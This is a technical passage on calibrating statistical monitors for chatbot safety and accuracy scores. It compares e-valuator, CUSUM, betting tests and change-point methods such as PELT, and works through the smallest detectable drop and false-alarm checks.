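The single threshold and the calibrated version of e-valuator met their false alarm targets for both models. The fixed-limit version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. Errors in estimating the likelihood ratio are a likely reason, since Sadhuka and colleagues give the same explanation for a related rule that exceeded its targets in their tests.

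At strict targets, the fixed-limit version of e-valuator had the highest power, meaning it caught the largest share of wrong solutions, but it raised too many false alarms on Mistral. The calibrated version did about as well as the stricter form of the single threshold. The single threshold raised its alarms after about half of the solution on average, much earlier than either version of e-valuator.

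Each monitor's average delay includes only the wrong solutions that it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases, where the signs of failure appear late, will have a longer average delay even if it is just as fast on the rest. Comparing delays only on wrong solutions that every monitor caught would avoid this problem.

Two further tests used harmful content from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and the FineHarm dataset. In the red-teaming conversations, people tried over several turns to get harmful replies from a model, and ratings of their success served as labels. At each turn, Llama Guard scored the whole conversation so far. FineHarm contains single replies. A classifier trained on FineHarm scored them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). All the monitors met their false alarm targets on both datasets.

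The single threshold had the highest power on FineHarm, close to 100%. The calibrated version of e-valuator had the highest power on the red-teaming conversations, though still below 80%. The single threshold was again faster on both. The red-teaming result is more relevant to a chatbot because it is the only one of these tests with multi-turn conversations.

Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two datasets to the quality of the scores. They saw a similar effect when they replaced the correctness scores for Mistral's solutions with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false alarm target of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to about 50%. Calibration can control the false alarm rate for any score, but a monitor that uses a poor score will still miss many failures.

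### Why e-valuator did better in its own tests

Sadhuka and colleagues found a clearer advantage for e-valuator. They tested it on six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions, and also included a single calibrated threshold like the one Schirmer and colleagues use. The results for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, show the difference at a false alarm target of 40%:

| Monitor | False alarms | Failures caught |
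|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration for false alarms | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio with a limit close to 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Single calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator, calibrated version | 31% | 78% |

The single threshold raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, which helps explain its low power. Ties between scores may be one reason. For the agents that used tools, Sadhuka and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to write down a probability as the score, and such answers tend to repeat a few round numbers. When many successful runs have the same lowest score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. The likelihood ratio combines several scores, so it has fewer ties.

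E-valuator was also faster in these tests. On mathematics problems, with a target of 30%, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies used different models and scores, and measured delay differently. Both results are weak evidence of which monitor would be faster on a chatbot's safety scores.

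The single threshold is easier to try first because it needs only safe conversations. E-valuator also needs failures, and enough long conversations to train a classifier for the later turns. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough. An operator with that many can compare both monitors on the same held-out conversations.

### Ties can silence a monitor

*PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests warnings of failure for AI agents, shows that ties can prevent a monitor from ever raising an alarm. Its monitor sorted runs into a limited number of risk states and set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate. Of the 48 versions of the monitor (three for each configuration), 25 never raised an alarm. Successful runs had reached the highest risk state so often that raising an alarm at that state would have exceeded the target rate.

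The method worked where the scores separated runs well. On one benchmark, it caught 83.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%. Another setting on that benchmark gave a false alarm rate of 11.2%, slightly over the target, which can happen by chance in a finite test set. For several versions of the monitor, storing the scores with less numerical precision let tied scores through and increased false alarms.

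Whole-number safety scores from 1 to 5 will have the same problem. If 4 of 199 safe conversations contain a score of 1 and another 30 have a lowest score of 2, a 5% false alarm target allows alarms only for a score of 1, so the actual rate will be about 2%. Averaging several runs of the judge would give finer scores.

### Setting the rate of missed failures instead

When a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, the operator can calibrate the threshold on unsafe conversations instead. Schirmer and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that keeps the corrected share of missed conversations within a target. With 99 unsafe conversations and a target of 10%, at most 9 may go undetected.

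When the threshold is set to limit missed failures, the false alarm rate depends on the scores. In the mathematics test, this rate was high when the target for missed failures was low, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. A single threshold generally can't guarantee limits on both rates. An operator can check whether the scores are good enough by setting a separate threshold for each limit. If the threshold needed to catch 90% of failures would interrupt a third of safe conversations, the operator needs a better scoring method.

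Schirmer and colleagues say e-valuator can't control missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues say it can if the two hypotheses are swapped. The monitor would then flag a run unless its scores gave enough evidence of success. Neither paper tests this swapped version.

### Scores that depend on the turn number

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold does not adjust for systematic changes in scores from one turn to the next. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor can be much too insensitive at some turns. In an earlier example, acceptable conversations averaged 9.5 on the first turn, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8.5 on the second, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, a single threshold of about 6.9 gives a 5% false alarm rate over both turns. Nearly all the false alarms come from the second turn,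 and a first reply that scores 7.5 raises no alarm even though it is four standard deviations below the first-turn average.

The operator can correct this by subtracting each turn's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation before looking for the lowest value. The limits in the example then become about 8.5 on the first turn and 6.5 on the second. The overall rate is still 5%, but the first reply, which scored 7.5, now raises an alarm. The means and standard deviations should come from a separate set of conversations, because a conversation looks slightly more typical when its own scores are included in the average.

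*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind to detect failures in robots. It estimates the normal score at each step from 30% of the successful runs and sets the threshold from the other 70%. It pads shorter runs with their final score so that all runs have the same length. For a new type of task, the guarantee is only approximate, because the reference runs come from other tasks. A chatbot that receives questions on new topics would have the same limitation.

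Too few conversations reach the later turns to give a reliable mean score for each one. An operator could pool turns, such as 10 to 15, or fit a smooth curve through the means. The false alarm guarantee still holds if this choice is poor, because the final calibration uses whole conversations.

### Average run length for a stream without an end

For a daily series, operators usually set the alarm threshold to achieve a target average run length until a false alarm. They can't rank complete safe series because they have only one series, and it has no end. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, tables give the threshold that achieves the target.

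When scores aren't normally distributed, the operator can simulate series by drawing days at random, with replacement, from the reference period. The operator runs the chart on several thousand of these series, calculates the average time to the first alarm, and adjusts the limit until that average reaches a target such as 741 days. This works better for a CUSUM or an EWMA than for a chart of single scores, because 30 reference days provide very little information about a score so low that it occurs once in 741 days.

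Drawing single days removes any autocorrelation, so the result is right only if the days are independent. Drawing blocks of consecutive days keeps the correlation within each block, but 30 days contain only four separate weeks.

### Bootstrapped control limits

Simple resampling also treats the baseline as exactly right. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, developed a procedure that allows for errors in it. Their chart is a multivariate EWMA that monitors whether a prediction model still fits new data. (The "scores" in the title are mathematical derivatives that measure this fit, not quality ratings.)

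The procedure uses two nested loops of bootstrap resampling. Each outer round draws an artificial reference period from the real one and refits the baseline. Each inner round draws artificial future data from the observations that the outer round left out. With 100 outer rounds and 200 inner rounds in each, this gives 20,000 artificial futures. The control limit at each time is the value that only a share α of these futures exceed.

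On average, an outer round leaves out about 37% of the observations. Because this group is small, its mean is uncertain, which makes the artificial futures vary too much and the limits too wide. Wu and Apley derive a correction for this.

In simulations with 2,000 reference observations and a target of 0.001 false alarms per look, the procedure's actual false alarm rate stayed close to the target. An earlier method, which fitted the baseline to half of the data and set the limit from the other half, had a rate over 0.06. On a daily chart, a rate of 0.06 would put about 22 normal days a year outside the limit.

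The procedure assumes that observations are independent. It controls the false alarm rate at each look rather than the average run length, because simulating run lengths with two rounds of resampling would take too much computation. For an EWMA, the false alarm rate doesn't translate directly into an average run length, because false alarms come in clusters.

An operator can apply the same idea to a safety score by recalculating μ and σ in each outer round. If the scores are correlated, both rounds should draw blocks of days, though Wu and Apley did not test this.

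### Tests that accumulate evidence as winnings

A betting test measures evidence of a change by how much money an imaginary bettor would have won. In the running example, the bettor bets each day that the next score will be below 8.0. A score of s multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + 0.4 × (8.0 − s),

which is 1.2 for a score of 7.5 and 0.8 for a score of 8.5. Scores can't exceed 10, so the multiplier is never below 0.2 and the bettor never goes broke. If the mean is still 8.0, the bet is fair and the bettor gains nothing on average.

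Because the day of the change is unknown, the bettor also receives one new unit of money each day. The total is

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + 0.4 × (8.0 − s(t))), starting from M(0) = 0.

As long as nothing changes, the bettor's money M on day t averages t, the amount paid in so far. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on the first day T that M reaches 741. The average of M on day T equals the average of T, and M is at least 741 on that day, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 741 days. This proof does not require normal scores or a known σ.

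The guarantee makes detection slower. For the ten scores used to illustrate the CUSUM, which averaged 7.39 from the third day on, M is 36 on the tenth day. If later scores all equalled 7.39, the betting test would raise an alarm on the 24th day, whereas the CUSUM, with a similar average run length, signalled on the ninth. Much of the CUSUM's speed comes from a limit that is exact for independent normal scores with a known mean and σ.

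The bets must be fair given all earlier scores, so autocorrelation breaks the guarantee. In a positively correlated series, a low score is likely to be followed by another, so betting on a second low score is profitable even when nothing has changed. Betting that the score will be below an AR(1) prediction, instead of below 8.0, would make the bets fair again if the model is right. But the prediction would adapt to a lasting drop, which is the same weakness a residual chart has. An error in the baseline also breaks the guarantee. If the true mean is 7.9 instead of 8.0, the bettor's money grows by an average of 4% a day even though the system hasn't changed.

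*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an unknown baseline from a set of reference examples. Its guarantee on the average run length is exact only as this set grows without limit. In the paper's simulations, 30 examples were enough to keep the average run length close to or above its target. The method assumes independent observations.

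Their main addition is that the bettor can learn what to bet on. It may use everything seen so far, as long as it places each bet before the next observation arrives. In one version, a language model reads the incoming texts, guesses what has changed and turns the guess into a yes-or-no question. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version soon found the right question and detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure.

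Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on real clinical notes drafted by an AI system in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the versions that learned what to bet on detected the update faster than the fixed monitors. But many of the rheumatologists who used the system said the update had improved the notes, making them better structured and less wordy. An operator who wants alarms only for declines would have to restrict the bets to low safety scores, as in the chatbot example.

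## Working out how large a drop can be detected

Whether a calibrated monitor detects a drop of a given size depends on how many scores it receives and how much they vary. Şenol ran the most direct test on conversations, applying calibrated detectors to dialogues in which every answer was either right or wrong. The test measured accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to replies labelled safe or unsafe.

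### Accuracy in short and long conversations

In one study, three models attempted 48 mathematics problems, each given in pieces. Letting the models see their own earlier replies lowered the share of problems solved by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout also solved fewer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The other study used dialogues of 100 turns. At each turn, the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse or payments from a budget, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the exact answer. To control the difficulty, Şenol first measured how hard each type of question was for each model. Of the 30 dialogues per model, 12 kept the same difficulty throughout. In the other 18, the questions became harder at a set turn, turn 34 at the earliest.

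Each model went through the dialogues both with the full history and with only the current turn and a summary of the state that the program had verified.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

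With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, even when the questions stayed easy. In those dialogues, it averaged 0.10–0.14 over turns 21–100, compared with 0.82–0.86 with the summary. The summary shortened the prompt, removed the need to track every update and left out the model's earlier mistakes, and the results don't show which of these mattered most.

An operator usually has no program that can supply the right answers, so Şenol also tracked measures that don't need them. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency, the agreement between repeated answers to the same question, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped. A model with the wrong stock count in its history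 can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents that work through long tasks. The first error tends to come early and per-step accuracy does not recover, yet no single step looks unusual. The paper recommends checking individual steps wherever a test is easy to run.

### What the detectors caught

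Şenol tested five detectors. Besides the CUSUM and the EWMA, they were:

- Page-Hinkley, a variant of the CUSUM that measures how far a running total has moved from its previous extreme
- DDM (Drift Detection Method), which uses the binomial distribution to judge whether an error rate has risen
- ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which looks for a change in the mean within a window of variable length.

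*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) notes that detectors like these are often very sensitive to the user's choice of threshold. A fair test therefore has to calibrate the detectors first.

One test replayed finished sessions from the mathematics study as a single stream. At session 49, the stream switched from sessions without the model's earlier replies to sessions with them. Şenol set the thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams, aiming for a false alarm in 5% of unchanged streams. The best combination of detector and measure raised an alarm after the switch in 6.7% of streams, barely above the 5% target for false alarms.

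The detectors had a better chance in the long dialogues with the summary, because accuracy there changed mainly when the questions became harder. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 changed dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B.

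For Llama, a simple threshold on coherence caught 11 of the 18 changed dialogues but also raised alarms in 6 of the 12 unchanged ones, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. For Gemma, it caught 16 of the 18 changed dialogues and raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged ones. The difference for Gemma is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0006), so coherence did respond to harder questions, but a 25% false alarm rate is too high for most uses.

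The 20-turn window was part of the problem. The monitor needed 20 turns to compute its first average and then discarded the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. By then, a change at turn 34 would have affected only seven of the 20 answers in the window, so a drop of 0.3 in accuracy would have lowered the average by about 0.1. The average would not show the full drop until turn 53, and many conversations end before then. The pilot by Liu and colleagues, for example, used twelve-turn conversations, which are too short to fill the window.

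Şenol later tried a CUSUM on single answers, with turns 1 to 30 of each dialogue as the baseline. It caught 13 of 18 changed dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. The thresholds came from GPT-4o-mini's own dialogues, where they gave no false alarms, so the result for that model makes the method look better than it should. For Llama, the same thresholds gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. Baseline errors may explain some of these, since a CUSUM is sensitive to them and 30 answers give only a rough average.

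The same CUSUM applied to coherence detected only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18, and it rarely gave an early warning. In dialogues where both coherence and accuracy raised an alarm, coherence did so first in 3 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama and 1 of 7 for Gemma.

The replay and the later CUSUM are post-hoc analyses, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test would be, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. A programming error kept ADWIN from raising any alarms in the original runs, though correcting it changed no conclusion. The models are small or old. For a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, even the hardest questions were too easy to be included, so accuracy may hold up for much longer in current systems.

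### When the decline starts at the first turn

None of the detectors could handle the collapse under the full history, because it began before there was a normal period to compare with. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averages about 0.26 over turns 1 to 30. A monitor that used this average as its baseline would measure a fall of 0.17 to the later level of 0.09, although the real fall was about 0.5.

The unchanged dialogues did not help set thresholds either, because they collapsed too. In most configurations, Şenol found no accuracy threshold that kept false alarms at 5%. The other measures detected at most 11% of the changes within 33 turns.

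A baseline taken from the same turn in other conversations works well when only a few conversations go wrong, but it cannot be used to detect a drop that they all share. If accuracy collapses by turn 20 in every conversation, the baseline for turn 20 will be low too. An operator then needs an outside standard, such as a minimum acceptable score or the score on the same question asked without the conversation history.

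On the mathematics problems, Şenol tried a version of the comparison without the history, using a measure of how ready the model was to answer. It separated later failures from successes only modestly (AUROC 0.63), and the most recent gap alone did slightly better (0.67). The measure mostly showed that a model had already fallen behind. Comparing the answers themselves might work better, but Şenol did not test this.

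### The smallest detectable drop

A short calculation shows how much of the poor detection was unavoidable. Suppose a monitor averages n independent answers, each correct with probability p₀ before a change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. A single answer has standard deviation

σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the change and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it,

and the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n or σ₁/√n. To keep the false alarm rate at α, the monitor needs a threshold of

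k = p₀ − z(1−α) × σ₀/√n,

where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. After the drop, the average varies around p₁. It falls below k with probability β or more only if k is at least z(β) × σ₁/√n above p₁. Putting the two conditions together gives

δ ≥ (z(1−α) × σ₀ + z(β) × σ₁)/√n.

For a false alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. With p₀ = 0.8 and 20 turns, σ₀ is 0.40. Because σ₁ depends on δ, the solution takes some trial and error. At δ = 0.24, σ₁ is 0.50 and the right-hand side is

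(1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50)/√20 ≈ 0.24.

So accuracy has to fall from 0.80 to 0.56 before a single look at 20 turns has an 80% chance of catching it. Şenol also gives the values for averages over several dialogues and for a monitor that looks at every turn from 34 to 100:

| | One dialogue | Six dialogues | Eighteen dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 67 looks | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

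The second row divides the 5% false alarm rate by 67, which allows 0.075% per look. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 turns. For a single dialogue with independent answers, the smallest drop that a rule of this kind can detect therefore lies between 0.24 and 0.38. The harder questions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so the frozen monitor had little chance of catching most of the changes.

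The normal approximation also slightly understates the smallest detectable drop. An average of 20 answers moves in steps of 0.05, and the formula allows an alarm at 13 or fewer correct answers, which has a false alarm rate of 8.7%. Lowering the limit to 12 cuts the rate to 3.2% but raises the smallest detectable drop from 0.24 to 0.27. For a conversation of six turns, the exact calculation gives a smallest detectable drop of 0.53, a fall from 0.80 to 0.27 across all six turns.

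Autocorrelation makes small drops harder to detect. At ρ = 0.5, 20 turns provide about as much information as 7 independent ones. Replacing n = 20 with 20/3 in the formula raises the single-look value from 0.24 to about 0.41. This figure is rough because ρ itself may change when accuracy falls, and because a normal approximation is poor for so few effective observations.

The formula is simpler for numerical scores whose standard deviation σ stays the same:

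δ ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n ≈ 2.5σ/√n.

If single-turn scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the average of six turns has to fall by about 1.0 point for the drop to be detected, and the average of 20 turns by 0.56. In the running example, where a daily mean has σ = 0.5, a weekly average has to fall by 0.47 points and a monthly one by 0.23.

Detecting a change takes far more data when failures are rare. At a single look, a monitor needs about 800 replies to detect a rise in unsafe replies from 1% to 2%, and about 8,000 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula to plan a test of safety judges. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun, detecting an extra 5 percentage points of changed verdicts takes about 185 items, and detecting an extra 3 points takes 477. The study reached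 477 items for only one of its judges.

### Pooling conversations

Averaging over m conversations divides the smallest detectable drop by roughly √m. Şenol tested this in simulations with an accuracy of 0.80 before the change. A CUSUM or similar detector on one conversation had an 80% chance of catching the change within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 0.5. A drop of 0.2 was enough when six conversations were pooled at each turn, and a drop of 0.1 was enough with 18. The simulated detectors needed larger drops than the formula gives, partly because their thresholds were estimated from only 12 unchanged streams.

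Pooling also worked on the real dialogues. When Şenol combined the six dialogues with the same schedule, a CUSUM on their accuracy detected all three types of change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised an alarm in one of the four combined streams where nothing had changed.

All six dialogues in each group became harder at the same turn, so pooling by turn number was ideal. A faulty release in a live service affects conversations at whatever turn they have reached, so an operator should pool scores by date and time to detect one. Pooling by turn number is better for finding a weakness that appears only late in long conversations.

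The gain is smaller if conversations share influences such as a news event. If any two conversations have a correlation of r, then m of them are worth only

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.05, 18 conversations count as about 10, and 1,000 count as fewer than 20. Beyond a certain point, more traffic on the same day adds almost nothing, and only more days or a correction for the shared influence will help.

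Pooling can also hide a failure that affects only a few users. Suppose that k of m conversations drop by δ. The pooled average falls by kδ/m, while its noise is smaller than that of one conversation by a factor of √m. The drop therefore stands out more in the pool than in a single affected conversation only if

k > √m.

If both methods use the same threshold, pooling detects a drop better than monitoring each conversation separately when at least five of 18 conversations fail, or at least 32 of 1,000. But separate monitoring needs stricter thresholds to keep total false alarms down, so pooling can do better with slightly fewer failures.

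Engineers face the same choice with networks of sensors. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) describes two basic rules. One raises an alarm when any single sensor's CUSUM does, and the other when the sum of all the CUSUMs crosses a threshold. Earlier simulations had favoured the sum unless very few sensors were affected. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared the rules and found the sum faster when three or more sensors changed. A compromise is to add up only the few largest CUSUMs, which could suit a service whose operator expects failures in a handful of conversations at a time.

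The sum works best if the changes happen together. Attacks by individual users reach different streams at different times. For such changes, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes a proposal to run a CUSUM on each stream and respond to the first alarm. A pooled chart cannot show whether a particular user is at risk, so an operator who needs to protect individuals must also monitor each conversation, although this will detect only large drops.

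### The shortest possible delay

The calculation so far applies to a threshold on an average. A result by Gary Lorden from 1971 gives a rough limit for any detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

mean delay ≥ ln(ARL₀)/D,

where ARL₀ is the average run length to a false alarm and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence for the change in each new observation. For right-or-wrong answers,

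D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5, D is 0.22. A false alarm rate of 5% over 67 turns corresponds to an average run length of about 1,300 turns, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 7.2. The shortest mean delay is then about 7.2/0.22, or 32 turns. Pooling m independent conversations multiplies D by m:

| Drop from 0.8 | One conversation | Six conversations | Eighteen conversations |
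|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 255 turns | 42 turns | 14 turns |
| 0.2 | 69 turns | 11 turns | 4 turns |
| 0.3 | 32 turns | 5 turns | 2 turns |
| 0.5 | 12 turns | 2 turns | 1 turn |

These values agree well with the simulations by Şenol. In those simulations, detectors monitoring one, six and eighteen dialogues caught drops of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively, within 33 turns 80% of the time. The corresponding delays in the table are 12, 11 and 14 turns. The poor results for single dialogues therefore come mainly from a lack of data, and a better detector would not have helped much.

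The limit is exact only when false alarms are extremely rare. For the CUSUM in the running example, which has one false alarm every 931 days, the limit gives a delay of 13.7 days for a 1σ drop, but the chart's actual mean delay is 10.4 days. The table is accurate enough for deciding whether a monitor is worth building, but not for predicting its exact delay.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same limit to the point within a single reply where a model starts making things up. The test used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination that human annotators had marked. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a small neural network whose output fed a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the hallucinations. No detector caught more than 40% at this setting.

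The delay of 11.5 tokens covers only the hallucinations that the detector caught. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest delay possible in that text, the average delay was 56–66 tokens for the detectors tested. The test also allowed frequent false alarms, on average more than one in a typical text of about 120 tokens.

Most of the difference between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens came from the score. By Itkin's estimate, each token carried 3.5 units of evidence, but the network's score captured only 0.78 units. Rescaling the score cannot recover the rest, because the threshold scales with it. Replacing a linear score with a nonlinear one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut it by another 4.5 tokens.

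### Checking the false alarm rate

A detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known, and a small test can leave that rate wide open. If a monitor gives a false alarm in a share f of unchanged streams, the chance of seeing none in n independent streams is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still has a 5% chance of producing no alarms is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 12 unchanged streams, the upper limit f is 0.22, so a monitor that raises a false alarm in 22% of conversations would have a 5% chance of raising none in the test. With two streams, the number of combined streams Şenol had for each model, f is 0.78.

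An operator needs 59 unchanged streams without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, or 93 streams if there is one alarm. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 streams without an alarm. Pooling increases the number of conversations needed, since 59 streams of six conversations each require 354 conversations.

A few false alarms can be more informative than none. The later CUSUM gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues for Llama. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur only 2% of the time, so the rate was almost certainly higher than 5%.

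Detection rates from small tests are just as uncertain. The frozen CUSUM caught 6 of 18 changed dialogues for Llama, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 13% to 59%. Safe conversations are usually plentiful, so an operator can measure false alarms precisely with little effort. Real failures are scarcer, but an operator can estimate the detection rate by lowering the scores in stored safe conversations by a known amount, from a chosen turn onwards, and counting how many trigger an alarm in time.

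## Locating the change after an alarm

An alarm usually comes some time after the scores have dropped. To find the cause, an operator needs to estimate when the drop began, and can now use scores from before and after the suspected date.

### Reading the date from a CUSUM path

The simplest estimate of the change date is the date of the first score after the CUSUM total was last zero. In the ten-score series, the total was last zero on the second day, so the estimated date is the third day, six days before the alarm.

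This works because the CUSUM total is the largest sum of the terms μ − K − s(t) over all starting days, and the day after the last zero is the starting day that gives this sum. If the scores are independent and normal and the mean has dropped by 2K, that day is also the most likely date of the change.

The estimated date can be too late if a few good scores after the change return the total to zero, or too early if a few bad scores come just before it. A slow decline has no single change date. If the mean score of the chatbot in the running example falls by 0.02 points a day, it takes about 12 days to drop below 7.75. Until then the total tends to return to zero, so the estimated date will tend to be well after the decline began.

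### Searching the record for one change

A retrospective search does not need a baseline. It tries every way of splitting the record in two, and for each split it adds up the squared distances of the scores from the mean of their own segment. The best split has the smallest sum. If the two segments contain n₁ and n₂ scores, the split reduces the sum of squares by

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (difference between the two means)².

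Some split always reduces the sum, even when nothing has changed, so a change has to earn its place. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give the usual condition:

C(before) + C(after) + β < C(whole record),

where C is the cost of a segment, here its sum of squares, and β is a penalty for each change. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion. A new change adds two unknowns, a date and a level, so with this criterion β is 2σ² ln n for n scores.

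For the ten-score series, the best split is again just before the third day. It reduces the sum of squares from 0.98 to 0.27, a gain of 0.70. But the penalty is 2 × 0.25 × ln 10 = 1.15, so the search reports no change. The CUSUM used the old level from the reference period, but the search has to estimate it from the two scores before the drop, which are too few. If the operator adds 30 earlier days that all scored close to 8.0, the gain rises to about 2.4 and the penalty only to 1.84. The search then accepts a change on the third day of the original series.

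### Several changes and PELT

A six-month record may contain several changes. The search then minimises the total sum of squares within segments plus a penalty β for each change. Trying every combination of dates is impractical, because 180 days have 2^179 of them.

Binary segmentation is a quick approximation that finds the best single change, splits the record there and repeats the search in each part. It can miss a temporary fault. Suppose the chatbot's mean falls from 8.0 to 7.0 for ten days in the middle of a 100-day record and then recovers. Leaving noise aside, the best single split gains only 0.8, against a penalty of 2.3, so the method stops without finding either change, even though fitting both together would gain 9.0, against a penalty of 4.6.

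An exact search builds the answer up one day at a time. Let F(t) be the lowest possible cost for the first t scores, starting from F(0) = −β. If the last change came just after day u, the cost is the best one for the first u days plus the cost of the final segment, so

F(t) = min over u < t of [F(u) + C(u+1, …, t) + β].

Recording which u gave the minimum for each t lets the operator trace all the changes back from the end.

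PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Killick and colleagues introduced, gives the same answer with less computation. Once F(u) + C(u+1, …, t) is at least as large as F(t), it permanently stops considering u as the last change, because a segmentation with its last change at t will always do at least as well. If changes keep occurring as the record grows, computing time grows in proportion to the number of scores instead of its square. The speedup hardly matters for a daily series, since 1,000 days involve only about 500,000 segments, but it does matter for a record of every reply.

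Killick and colleagues compared PELT with binary segmentation on hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, looking for changes between calm and stormy periods. PELT found 17 changes. Binary segmentation found six, with none between 2008 and 2012, although storms return every winter.

A single extreme score can also produce two false changes, one on either side of it. In a record of 100 days, putting a score 5σ below the rest in its own segment reduces the squared error by about 25σ², which exceeds the 18σ² penalty for two changes. Setting a minimum segment length of several days prevents this.

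### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that updates its estimate of the date with every new score. It tracks the run length r, which is the number of scores since the last change, and keeps a probability for each possible value. When a score arrives, the method

- calculates how well each run length predicted it, using only the scores in that run
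- multiplies the probability of each run length by that result
- moves a share 1 − H of each product to run length r + 1 and the remaining share H to run length zero
- rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The operator has to choose H, the probability of a change at any one step. If changes come every 250 days on average, H is 1/250.

The choice of H can change the conclusion when the evidence is moderate. In the ten-score series, suppose the level before any change is known to be 8.0 and new levels are normally distributed around 8.0 with a standard deviation of one point. With H = 1/250, the probability that a change has occurred by the tenth day is about 43%. With H = 1/30, which would suit a team that releases something every month, it is almost 90%.

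The basic method treats the scores within a run as independent. When they are correlated, a chance series of low scores can look like the start of a new run.

### Why autocorrelation creates spurious changes

Penalised segmentation has the same problem, and often in a worse form. The penalty has to exceed the gain that chance variation in the segment means can produce. In a long AR(1) series, the variance that matters for these means is σ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Analysts often estimate the noise from successive differences, but as with moving ranges on a control chart, that estimate gives σ²(1 − ρ). The penalty is then too small by a factor of

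(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)².

The last column below gives the chance that a split in the exact middle of 100 unchanged scores would pass with the penalty 2σ² ln n, when σ² comes from differences:

| ρ | Variance that matters | Estimate from differences | Penalty too small by | Chance that the middle split passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ² | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3σ² | 0.5σ² | 6 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 9σ² | 0.2σ² | 45 | 63% |

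A search tries every date, so it is even more likely to find a false change. A penalty based on the ordinary standard deviation would still be too small, by factors of 3 and 9.

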